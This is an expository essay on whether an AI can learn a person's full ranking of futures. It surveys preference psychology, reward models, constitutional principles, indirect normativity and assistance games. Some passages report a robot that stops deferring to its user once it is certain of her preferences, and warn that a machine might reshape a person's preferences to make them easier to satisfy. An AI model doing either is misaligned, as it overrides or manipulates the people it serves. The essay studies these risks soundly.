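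The model can include far more than Ana ever thinks about. Wentworth compares it to a program that works out parts of a calculation only when they are needed. Ana can care about the happiness of a stranger she will never hear of, because she needs to consider him only if one of her choices affects him. A procedure like this could assign a value to a vast number of futures without taking up much space. But no one could learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people those choices never affect.

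This changes the dispositional account. What Ana says after seeing a summary reflects her estimate of how well each future goes. To find out which future she prefers, we would have to ask what she would choose if she knew the true values of the variables she cares about. Someone must then work out which facts in each future correspond to those variables.

For some variables, there may be no such facts. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, even a complete description of the world won't show which of two futures is better for them. The same could happen with more ordinary ideas if the person's model of the world is mistaken. Her procedure would work on her own descriptions of futures but give no definite result for the actual futures.

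### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, starts with something smaller still. In the interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), he describes someone going to the cinema who would like a friend to come. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend's presence or absence. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting this preference. Armstrong calls it a *partial preference* and says it isn't a general rule for what she wants in every circumstance.

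Armstrong describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers the last of these the hardest to deal with. Suppose voters elect a leader who then starts acting like an authoritarian. People may believe both that they should resist tyranny and that they should put up with bad governments until the next election, and this leader's government has features of both. Armstrong thinks people don't yet have a preference here, because they have never considered this situation. Russell would presumably reply that each of them would still react in some way if it arose. Armstrong could accept that but deny that the reaction reveals a preference they already had.

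Armstrong nevertheless wants to combine a person's partial preferences into one utility function. By default, his method adds up her preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It combines preferences about her own identity more cautiously, to avoid sacrificing any one of them too much. She can also have preferences about how to combine her preferences, and these can override the defaults. Armstrong designed the method to always produce a result.

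If he is right, the method partly determines the complete ranking. Ana's three rules about Luis, the hay and the weather are consistent with 14 complete rankings of her weekends. A different default could select another of the 14 and still fit everything Ana has ever thought about these weekends. A compact procedure would still produce the ranking, but only part of that procedure would be in Ana's head.

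### Indifference, ignorance and incomparability

If Ana has no preference between two futures, she may be indifferent, so they tie. She may also not know which she would prefer. Or the futures may be *incomparable* for her, meaning that she neither prefers one nor considers them equal.

Philosophers use small improvements to test whether someone is indifferent between two options. Suppose Ana can't choose between a life as a librarian and a life as a coal miner, and we add 100 euros a year to the librarian's pay. If she had considered the two lives exactly equal, the extra money would make her choose the librarian's life, so if she still can't choose, she was not indifferent.

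This test can't distinguish incomparability from ignorance. If Ana doesn't know how much she would hate coal dust, 100 euros won't help her decide either. Russell describes two sources of such uncertainty. A person may lack facts about her own tastes, as Russell did about durian, and could learn them by tasting the fruit or comparing her DNA with that of people who love it. Or she may be unable to work out the consequences, like a player comparing two positions in Go. Enough information and thought would remove both kinds of uncertainty, but two incomparable futures would remain incomparable. Ana can never examine two complete futures thoroughly enough to be certain that they are incomparable for her.

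She may also be unable to notice small differences. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a single scale of value and a threshold. Suppose the librarian's life scores 50, the miner's scores 52, and Ana notices only differences of more than 5. Raising the librarian's score to 53 leaves her undecided, but raising it to 60 makes her prefer the librarian's life.

In the same paper, true incomparability comes from having more than one scale. One simulated option scores 9.47 on the first scale and 3.05 on the second, while another scores 9.1 and 8.88, so each is better on one scale. If the person prefers an option only when it is better on both, raising the 9.47 to 20 or even 1,000 still leaves neither option preferred. So a large improvement can reveal something that a small one can't, if we know which scale it affects.

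### What gaps in a ranking would cost

According to Armstrong, people who lack a utility function "just lose value". Ana, for example, can't compare A with B, and A-plus is a slightly better version of A. She might trade A-plus for B, since she has no preference between them, and later trade B for A for the same reason. She would then have A, which she considers worse than the A-plus she started with. Armstrong expects pressures of this kind to push people towards utility functions as they gain more control over their own minds.

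Ana could avoid the loss without filling the gap. She only has to remember what she has given up and refuse any exchange that would leave her with something worse. The argument shows that gaps can lead to losses for someone who forgets or ignores her past choices, but it doesn't show that Ana must have a complete ranking.

A ranking with an arbitrary pattern of gaps takes more space to store than a complete ranking. Suppose N futures are divided into two equal groups. For each pair with one future from each group, Ana either prefers the one from the first group or finds the two incomparable, and she has no other preferences. Every combination of these choices is consistent, because no chain of preferences is longer than one step. Each of the N²/4 choices takes one bit to record. For the 140 trillion weather records, that makes about 5 × 10^27 bits, compared with 6.4 × 10^15 for a complete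 ranking. Such a list exceeds the most generous estimate of the brain's storage capacity at 28 features, compared with 47 for a complete ranking.

A ranking can also be short enough to store as a list if it leaves most futures unranked. If Ana has views about only 5,000 of the weather records, she can store those records in order of preference. Naming a record takes 47 bits, so the list takes 235,000 bits, which she could learn in six and a half hours. She would not need a compact procedure, even though the number of possible futures is astronomical.

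### When Ana has to choose anyway

Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens if a machine doesn't allow for incomparability. They build on an existing model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. The robot suggests an alternative to what she was going to do. It can carry out its suggestion immediately, do nothing, or let her decide.

A robot can't do better than defer to a person who never makes mistakes about what she prefers. If she does make mistakes and the robot is certain that it knows her preferences, it does better by deciding for her. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices, and the version that ignored its own uncertainty never deferred.

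Now suppose Ana has two scales of value, one for her family and one for the farm. Future A scores 8 for family and 3 for the farm, and future B scores 4 and 7. She chooses by weighing the two scales against each other. The weights are roughly equal but vary a little from day to day, so she chooses A on some days and B on others. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person like this looks to the robot as if she were making mistakes, even though she is rational. A robot that is certain of her preferences will then stop deferring to her.

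Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, usually without letting them say the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues call this "flawed from the start". In their model, letting Ana say she can't compare the options solves the problem, because no other action is then better on both of her scales than deferring. This is weaker than showing that deferring is best. If the robot's own options are incomparable, it remains undecided and does nothing.

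The model also gives Ana two utility functions, each of which assigns a value to everything she might be asked about. Gaps of this kind don't reduce what she has to store, since she needs two complete rankings instead of one. Armstrong thinks people's views often stop at the situations they have considered. If Ana's do, she has no such functions for a robot to discover. A robot that fits two utility functions to her answers will still compare all the futures she hasn't considered, but those comparisons will come from the robot's own assumptions.

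## Evidence on whether preferences are retrieved or constructed

When Ana says which of two things she prefers, she may be retrieving a preference she already had or constructing one because somebody asked. The counting argument rules out retrieval from a full ranking of complete futures, but she could memorize a ranking of 60 snacks, much as people memorize a pack of cards. Psychologists and economists have been testing whether people keep rankings small enough to memorize for more than fifty years, in experiments with foods, bets and consumer goods.

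### Foods that nobody has tasted

Construction is easiest to study when people have no stored preference to retrieve. In 2013, the neuroscientists Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens had people choose between foods they had never eaten, each a mixture of two familiar ones, such as tea-jelly or pea-mousse. According to *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, participants first had to remember what each ingredient was like, then imagine the combination and use that to work out how much they would want it.

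The researchers also scanned the participants' brains, using an effect called repetition suppression. Neurons that have just responded to something usually respond less when it comes up again. So if a region responds less to one item when it follows another, some of the same neurons probably represent both. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* reports that a region at the front of the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the brain behind the forehead, represented the new combinations people were imagining. This fits the idea that the brain builds a new experience out of old ones. The evidence is indirect, though, and doesn't show how the brain gets from an imagined taste to a value.

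People might also use a cruder rule instead of imagining the outcome. *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations* compared how apes and people judged untasted mixtures of familiar ingredients. The human participants often avoided the mixture that contained their least favourite ingredient, even when the alternative was worth about the same to them. They may have put avoiding that ingredient above everything else, or they may have imagined the mixture and exaggerated how unpleasant it would be, a common mistake in predicting feelings. The samples were too small to tell which.

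### Snacks that everyone has tasted

For familiar foods, people could have stored values to retrieve. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to three dollars, and then chose between pairs of them. Each snack came up several times. If people had looked up a stored value each time, the values should have stayed the same, apart from random slips. But the values that an algorithm inferred from the sequence of choices shifted during the session.

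According to the reanalysis, this suggests that people build a value while they deliberate, by searching memory and imagining how desirable each snack would be. What comes to mind for one choice then influences the next. But the shifts alone don't rule out a stored list, because people may edit the list, for example by raising the stored value of pretzels after choosing them over crisps.

If people use memories as evidence of a food's value, they might choose foods that are easier to remember more often. *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions* tested this prediction with food photographs and then with food names. In the photograph experiment, one group took a recognition test to measure how memorable each picture was, and another group chose between the foods. People did not choose the more memorable foods more often in either experiment. This counts against the simplest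 version of the memory account. A subtler version remains possible, because a forgettable photograph of a potato may still remind people of many past meals.

The clearest cases of retrieval involve much simpler values than the pleasure of eating pretzels. In most experiments where people learn a value and later recall it, the value is a fixed sum of money that the experimenters assigned to an option. People can evidently store and reuse such values.

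### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If Ana has a settled preference between two options, she should show the same preference whether she chooses one or puts a price on each. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) designed pairs of bets to make people's choices and prices disagree. In one pair, the safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the risky bet pays $3.94.

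The participants first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people to choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price named | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
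| Stakes | Imaginary | Imaginary | Real money |
| Chose safe bet, priced risky bet higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose risky bet, priced safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

The percentages cover all the pairs that people judged. In the first experiment, when people chose the safe bet, they priced the risky bet higher 83% of the time.

Indifference doesn't explain this. In the first experiment, participants rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slightly) to 4 (very strongly). When they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they then contradicted themselves and 3.06 if they stayed consistent.

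Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between bets. To set a price, they start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for the risky bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while prices for the safe bets averaged seven cents less. A choice has no such starting point, because people can compare the bets feature by feature. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this explanation. A larger possible loss on the risky bet changed only people's choices, while a larger prize changed only their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one participant after the third experiment, and he described his two ways of judging as "two different models".

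Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had some experience with bets. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the finding was not a problem for economics, but the reversals persisted despite their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) recount.

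### Mistakes, random and systematic

Ana could also contradict herself because she has a settled preference and reports it badly.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the simplest version of this idea. It assumes that a fraction p of the participants' true preferences favour the safe bet, in both choosing and pricing, and that people sometimes give the opposite answer by accident, at rates that may differ between the two tasks. Under these assumptions, the observed frequencies determine the value of p × (1 − p). This value cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half, but it came out between 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments. Even if p were one half, accidents would produce both kinds of reversal equally often, whereas in the first experiment one kind was nearly 14 times as common as the other.

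Random slips can't be the whole explanation, but the test doesn't exclude systematic mistakes. Suppose someone can reliably tell which of two suitcases is heavier by lifting them, but overestimates the weight of any large suitcase when she states it in kilograms. Likewise, Ana may firmly prefer the safe bet but be bad at converting bets into dollars, in which case her choice reveals her preference and her price distorts it.

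The participants disagreed about how to understand their answers. After the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 and pressed them to remove the contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after hearing how somebody could exploit them. For example, if Ana prices the risky bet at $7 and the safe one at $4 but would rather play the safe one, a trader can sell her the risky bet for $7, swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for $4. She has lost $3 and holds neither bet, and the trader can repeat the trades. The other two participants refused to change any answers and insisted that their original ones expressed how they really felt.

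Those two may have been stubborn, or they may have had no single preference to misreport. If the second explanation is right, they had at least two rankings of the bets, and the form of the question determined which one they gave.

### Random numbers and prices

A stronger claim is that people often have no settled price, even for ordinary goods. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, students said whether they would pay a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined which of the two answers would count, so a student could end up buying a product.

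Students with numbers in the top fifth were willing to pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth $16, even though the digits should have been irrelevant. The correlation between the digits and the stated prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. Psychologists call the arbitrary starting number an *anchor*.

The order of the prices barely changed. More than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people know how such things compare but not what each is worth to them. They propose that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. If she agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, for whatever reason, she remembers that as a precedent and will then price the better bottle above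 $25.

In a second experiment, 132 participants listened through headphones to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream, a sound with no market price. They then stated how much they would have to be paid to hear it again for different lengths of time. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. All of them had just heard the sound, so the difference can't be due to not knowing what it was like.

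Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used similar products with students in a laboratory. Among 79 people who named selling prices, the six correlations between price and a random number ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. Among 78 who named buying prices, all six were close to zero. When Fudenberg and colleagues replaced the products with simple lotteries, they found no effect. They note that the original experiment took place in a classroom, and that this or another small difference in procedure might explain the different results. If so, the effect is less general than it seemed. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound in 2014 and also found a weaker effect. In another experiment,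 with 316 participants, a random price did not change how much people asked for a bottle of wine.

Anchoring in general is well established. In a well-known 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, and people gave higher estimates when the wheel landed on a higher number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measurements from many kinds of experiments and reports a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. It also reports that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake. Both conditions held in the social security experiment, so its prices are much weaker evidence that preferences are constructed than the contradictory answers about bets, which researchers have reproduced more consistently.

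The failed replications don't show that people retrieve their prices, either. Someone could make up a price on the spot using a method that random numbers don't affect, such as guessing what a shop would charge and taking a bit off.

Precedents could also explain cases where the anchor has no effect. According to Ariely and colleagues, a person who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice had been arbitrary. Earlier, Ana's three rules about Luis, the hay and the weather left 14 possible rankings of her weekends, and picking out one of them would take at least four more answers. If she makes those answers up when somebody asks and then sticks to them, she will have a complete and consistent ranking. An observer who met her afterwards could not tell that she had recently made part of it up.

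### The order of considerations

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a more detailed account of construction called *query theory*. According to this theory, a person works out what something is worth by asking herself a series of questions, such as "why would I want to keep this?" and "why would I rather have the money?", and recalling answers from memory. Recalling reasons for one side first makes it harder to recall reasons for the other, so the order of the questions affects the value she arrives at.

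People who own a coffee mug typically ask at least twice as much for it as other people would give up to get one. Johnson and his colleagues found that owners tend to think first of reasons to keep the mug, while people without one think first of reasons to prefer the money. When people listed their reasons in the opposite order, the gap could disappear. Changing the order could also produce a similar gap between people who didn't own a mug.

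Query theory would help explain why summaries of a future matter so much. If one questioner starts with the farm and another with Luis, Ana may give different answers even when both tell her the same facts. This effect would differ from the earlier reversal over the farm, where each summary left something out.

Judging options separately can have a similar effect. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment by Hsee and others about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged each candidate separately favoured the first, presumably because they had no idea whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who compared the two favoured the second, because the difference in jobs outweighed the conviction. The comparison gave people useful information, so the change need not be a sign of confusion.

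### Whether practice uncovers preferences

Plott returned to the subject in 1996 with what he called the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people have consistent preferences, but their early choices can contradict each other because they act on impulse when a task is new to them. With practice, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices come to reflect those preferences.

Some of the later experiments with bets support him. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affected decisions inside and outside markets, and Collins and James credit them with making reversals less frequent. When people sell bets in repeated auctions, their first asking prices contradict their choices in the usual way, but by the end the contradictions involve significantly less money. In some experiments with repetition and feedback,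 the remaining reversals go in both directions about equally often. Random errors around a settled preference could produce that pattern, though they can't explain the original one.

Collins and James attribute preference reversals to the form of the question and randomness in people's choices acting together, so both explanations can be true.

But practice can make people's answers consistent without revealing a preference they already had. In the wine experiment, the sellers' asking prices moved closer together within each trading group. If each seller were discovering a private preference, we would have no particular reason to expect her price to approach those of the people she happened to trade with. She may instead have been learning what the others would pay. Ariely and colleagues also report that the effect of their anchors did not fade with experience, and that a market did not necessarily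 remove it. They would attribute what Plott calls discovery to people accumulating past choices to follow.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defended settled preferences on different grounds in 2008. He accepted that the wording of a question and the other options on offer affect people's answers, but argued that people also have inherent preferences that don't depend on such things. In his view, someone can have an inherent preference for a product she has never seen and discover it when she tries the product. This resembles Russell's view of durian. Simonson's view explains why people often react so firmly to new things, and why those reactions can last. But it is hard to test, because someone who reacts firmly to a new thing could have had the preference all along or formed it when trying the thing for the first time.

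For familiar and simple options, then, people probably rely on some stored values, including answers they have given before. They have to construct a value for new mixtures, and may construct much of the value even for snacks they have eaten for years. Ana could easily store these precedents, since even one a second for 80 years, at a thousand bits each, would fill less than a hundredth of the lower synapse-based estimate of her capacity.

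### From snacks to futures

Nobody has tested people on complete futures, so it is uncertain how far these results extend. Some evidence suggests that people use similar processes for different kinds of choices. In *A Common Mechanism Underlying Food Choice and Social Decisions*, Krajbich, Hare and colleagues (2015) fitted a model developed for visual judgments to people's choices between foods. The fitted model then accurately predicted decisions in which people balanced their own benefit against other people's. Those decisions are more like moral choices than picking a snack is, but they are still small and quick, whereas deciding whether to sell a farm can take years.

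People probably construct their preferences about futures more than their preferences about snacks, because few have valued or compared whole lives often enough to have precedents, and every complete future is a new combination, like tea-jelly but with millions of features. Ana may still have strong stored attitudes to some of those features. She has thought about Luis and the farm for most of her life, and an irrelevant number would probably not change her mind about either. People in the experiments on bets, by contrast, were judging things they had no reason to care about outside the laboratory.

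Plott's remedy would be hard to apply here. The bettors could practise because they saw what happened and then faced a similar choice again. Ana can practise parts of a future, by spending a summer near Luis or renting out a field for a year, but she can't live through both futures and then go back to choose between them.

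## What an AI would have to learn

The last step of the counting argument is that an AI meant to serve Ana's ranking must learn the procedure that generates it. This requirement doesn't apply to AIs with other purposes. A machine that only follows instructions has to understand what Ana asks for, and one that keeps to agreed norms, as a notary does, has to know the norms, but neither needs to know how she ranks every possible future.

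A machine with more memory than a brain still has to meet the requirement because its memory, like Ana's notebook, can hold only entries that something has already worked out.

"Learn the procedure" can mean at least four things:

| Reading | What the machine learns | Main evidence | How it handles a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate her judgements | Which of two options she would pick | Her past comparisons | Extends the pattern of her answers |
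| Recover her principles | Written reasons that fit her answers | Comparisons, or her own statements | Applies the principles |
| Model her deliberation | How she would judge after long reflection | Whatever shows how she thinks | Works out where the reflection would end |
| Consult her | When to act and when to ask | Her answers, requests and corrections | Asks, or does little |

### Imitating the judgements

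Developers of language models already imitate human judgements on a large scale. They show people two responses to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train a network, called a *reward model*, to give the preferred response a higher score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

A common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will pick each response. If one response leads by one point, its chance rises to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

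A reward model can learn from a modest amount of data. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model for long, knowledge-heavy answers that its developers trained on only 27,000 examples. The model did better than several competing models on tests unlike its training data. The general bounds given earlier would require hundreds of millions of comparisons for a network with just a million weights. Reward models can need fewer because developers usually build them from language models, which have already learned a great deal about what people write and like.

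Reward models can become less accurate when cases differ from their training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model agreed with 72.3% of human choices when the requests and responses resembled its training data. When the researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones, agreement fell to 65.7%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that a standard reward model's performance collapsed on a test designed to catch reliance on superficial patterns. A model trained with more help from a large language model did much better, so the weakness varies between designs.

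Imitation also copies habits that people might disown. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) used a language model to check two large collections of human choices for possible biases. When the model judged one response "overly lengthy", people had chosen that response about 57% of the time. Few of them would say they value excessive length. A reward model trained on their choices will still give it higher scores, and a language model trained on those scores will learn to write at length.

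A score also comes without a reason. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values. If a reward model ranks a future with the farm above one without it, Ana can't tell whether it has learned that she loves the place or that she often mentions it.

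### Recovering the principles

Findeis and colleagues try to recover reasons from the same kind of data. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by them. Findeis and colleagues start with the judgements and look for a short constitution that reproduces them.

Their method gives a language model one comparison at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the whole set of comparisons, and the method discards the principles that don't help predict the choices. To test the final constitution, the researchers have a language model use it to judge comparisons, then count how often its judgments match the human choices.

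The first test used 30 artificial comparisons based on three known rules, one of which was to prefer cats over dogs. The constitutions derived from these comparisons often came close to the original rules. The second test used human judgements of chatbot responses, with every judgement reversed so that the model could not succeed by relying on its usual preferences. The model matched 27% of the reversed judgements without a constitution, and 66% of unseen ones with a constitution derived from 65 comparisons. On the original judgements, the constitution gave no real improvement, because the model's usual preferences already matched them.

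Findeis and colleagues also produced personal constitutions for two people who had made only 9 and 12 comparisons. Each constitution improved predictions of that person's choices but transferred poorly to the other person. This is weak evidence about individuals, since the researchers had no further choices to test the constitutions on, and it is easy to find three principles that fit nine answers.

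They caution that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that none of them necessarily includes people's reasons for choosing. Some choices may also be too intricate for any short list of principles to capture. When accuracy matters most, they say, an uninterpretable reward model may be preferable.

An AI that has learned a person's principles also needs a procedure for applying them. Suppose Ana's constitution contains "keep the farm" and "live near Luis", but no rule for choosing when she can't have both. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of procedure matters, using three collections of human choices and six combinations of language models. The paper compared two ways of applying each constitution. In one, a language model read the principles and decided. In the other,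 each principle counted as one vote and the majority won.

The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The language model matched 64.5% of the human choices, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. Language models also varied in how they applied the principles. When two models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed 73% of the time on which response it favoured, compared with about 81% when the same model judged twice. After Clifford and colleagues rewrote unclear principles, the two methods agreed 78% of the time, and majority voting did almost as well as the language model.

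So a ranking procedure based on a page of principles is much larger than the page. Most of it is in the system that interprets the principles, which may be a network with billions of weights. The same is true of the constitution that an AI company writes for its own model, though that document records how the company wants the model to behave and isn't meant to reproduce any one user's ranking.

### Telling the machine or showing it

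Ana could skip the reconstruction and write her own principles. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences better this way or by making choices. Their 267 participants chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and the AI's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write well.

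Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the written instructions to another. Both copies predicted what the participant would do in 13 new problems. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71% of the time. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions.

Both figures are less impressive given that the model was right 65% of the time with no information about the participant. Most of its success came from what it had already learned about people and lotteries, so evidence about Ana would have to supply only the rest. A standard economic formula, which describes a person by her attitude to risk and allows for random error, reached 75%. In this narrow setting, a very compact procedure predicts people about as well as a large language model does.

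People seem to have difficulty putting their preferences into writing. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, a fresh copy of Claude using them was right 73% of the time, about as often as a copy given the choices. Choices had the biggest advantage over participants' own instructions among people who often departed from expected utility, for example by reversing their preference between two lotteries when all the chances of winning shrank by the same factor. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people take more considerations into account and find them harder to put into words.

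The averages don't show how much participants differed. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Of those who did better with one method, 56% handed their decisions to it, which is not significantly more than chance.

When Ana's words and choices conflict, the machine needs a rule for which to follow. Given both kinds of evidence, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts and another model, GPT-5.4, did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang measured accuracy by counting matches with later choices, so their test doesn't settle which a machine should follow. Someone who writes "avoid big risks" and then takes them may have described herself badly, or may have described how she would like to choose.

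### Modelling the deliberation

Ana might want a machine to follow the conclusions she would reach after thinking much longer, rather than her choices or her present instructions. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for all of humanity, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, the machine would do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, had thought longer and had become more like the people they hope to be.

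Yudkowsky's proposal is an example of *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, which defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The writer uses this definition because he supposes that his preferences form a utility function over possible worlds, but doubts that it has a simple specification and is sure that he doesn't know it.

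This definition fits the counting argument well because it assigns a value to every possible world without listing any. It takes one line, plus a description of the person and of the process. But like the rule for perfect play in chess, it may be impossible to carry out. A machine could only estimate where Ana's reflection would end, and she could not check the estimate without doing the reflection herself.

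Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to make the idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He presented what he believed was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The result depends on what counts as ideal reflection. Ana might reach different conclusions about the farm if she thought about it for a thousand years alone with a library than if she spent those years among friends who argued with her, for the same reason that two summaries of a future can lead her to different choices. Letting her choose the conditions helps, but she has to choose them before she has done the reflection.

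False beliefs raise a similar question. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes a person who smokes only because he believes it does little harm. An AI could help him smoke, as he wants, or act on what he would want if he knew the facts. The paper does not settle which it should do. A machine that models deliberation would tend to act on the informed preference, and the person may feel overruled.

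### Leaving the procedure in the person

Russell would leave the procedure in Ana's head and have the machine draw on it as needed. He formalizes this with *assistance games*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest game has one human and one robot, both trying to get as much as possible of whatever the human values, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might value and revises them as it watches her, listens to her and works beside her.

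In ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning*, a robot infers what a person values by watching her behave. In an assistance game, she knows that the robot is learning and may change what she does to help it. Ana might cut one strip of hay slowly to show where the field ends. A robot that mistook this for her normal way of working would conclude that she likes to mow slowly.

Uncertainty about what a person wants gives a robot a reason to ask. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that Ana wants the hay cut today, which would be worth 10 points to her, and a 40% chance that she wants it left to grow, in which case cutting it would be worth −10 points. Cutting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks and Ana answers correctly, it cuts only when she wants it to, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.

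Asking is worth less as her answers become less reliable. If she answers correctly with probability q, asking is worth 10q − 4 points. At q = 0.6, that is 2 points, the same as cutting without asking.

Russell lists several results of this kind. Under certain assumptions about its initial probabilities, a robot that solves the game leaves the human no worse off on average than if it were absent. A robot that is uncertain about her preferences has no reason to stop her switching it off, and may have a reason to let her. It also tends to leave things alone when it doesn't know whether she values them. Even if it knows nothing about her preferences, it can help by increasing the number of things she can do.

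Consulting Ana greatly reduces what the machine has to learn in advance, but it can't ask her about everything. A machine that makes a thousand decisions a minute has to identify which of them she would care about, and that already takes a rough copy of her procedure. It also has to decide what to tell her about each option, which raises the problem of summaries. And she may have no answer about a strange enough future until she is asked and has to construct one.

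Ana's preferences can also change while the robot is learning them. Russell asks whether a machine should help a person as she was in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. He warns that it might gradually shape her preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If Ana came to like whatever the robot did with the hay, the robot would satisfy her preferences perfectly.

### The queen that Ana lost

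On all four readings, a machine can learn Ana's values from what she does only if it knows how her behaviour relates to them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the machine can't learn this from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

One way to model a person is to divide her into two parts. The *reward function* specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, biases and oversights. A planner and reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce exactly her behaviour.

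Suppose Ana plays chess with Luis, moves her queen to a square where his knight can take it, and loses. Many pairs are compatible with her game:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks for winning moves, but sometimes overlooks a knight |
| Nothing | Makes these moves regardless of what she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Does what she wants most at each turn |
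| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Does what she wants least at each turn |
| To lose | Looks for losing moves as badly as in the first row, then applies the result in reverse |

The planner in the last row uses the one from the first row, which tries to win and sometimes fails. The new planner reverses whatever reward function it receives before passing it to the old one. If it receives a reward function for losing, it passes on one for winning, and the old planner then makes exactly the moves that Ana made, including the blunder.

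Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the behaviour. Watching more of Ana's games doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the machine can predict what she would do in every possible position.

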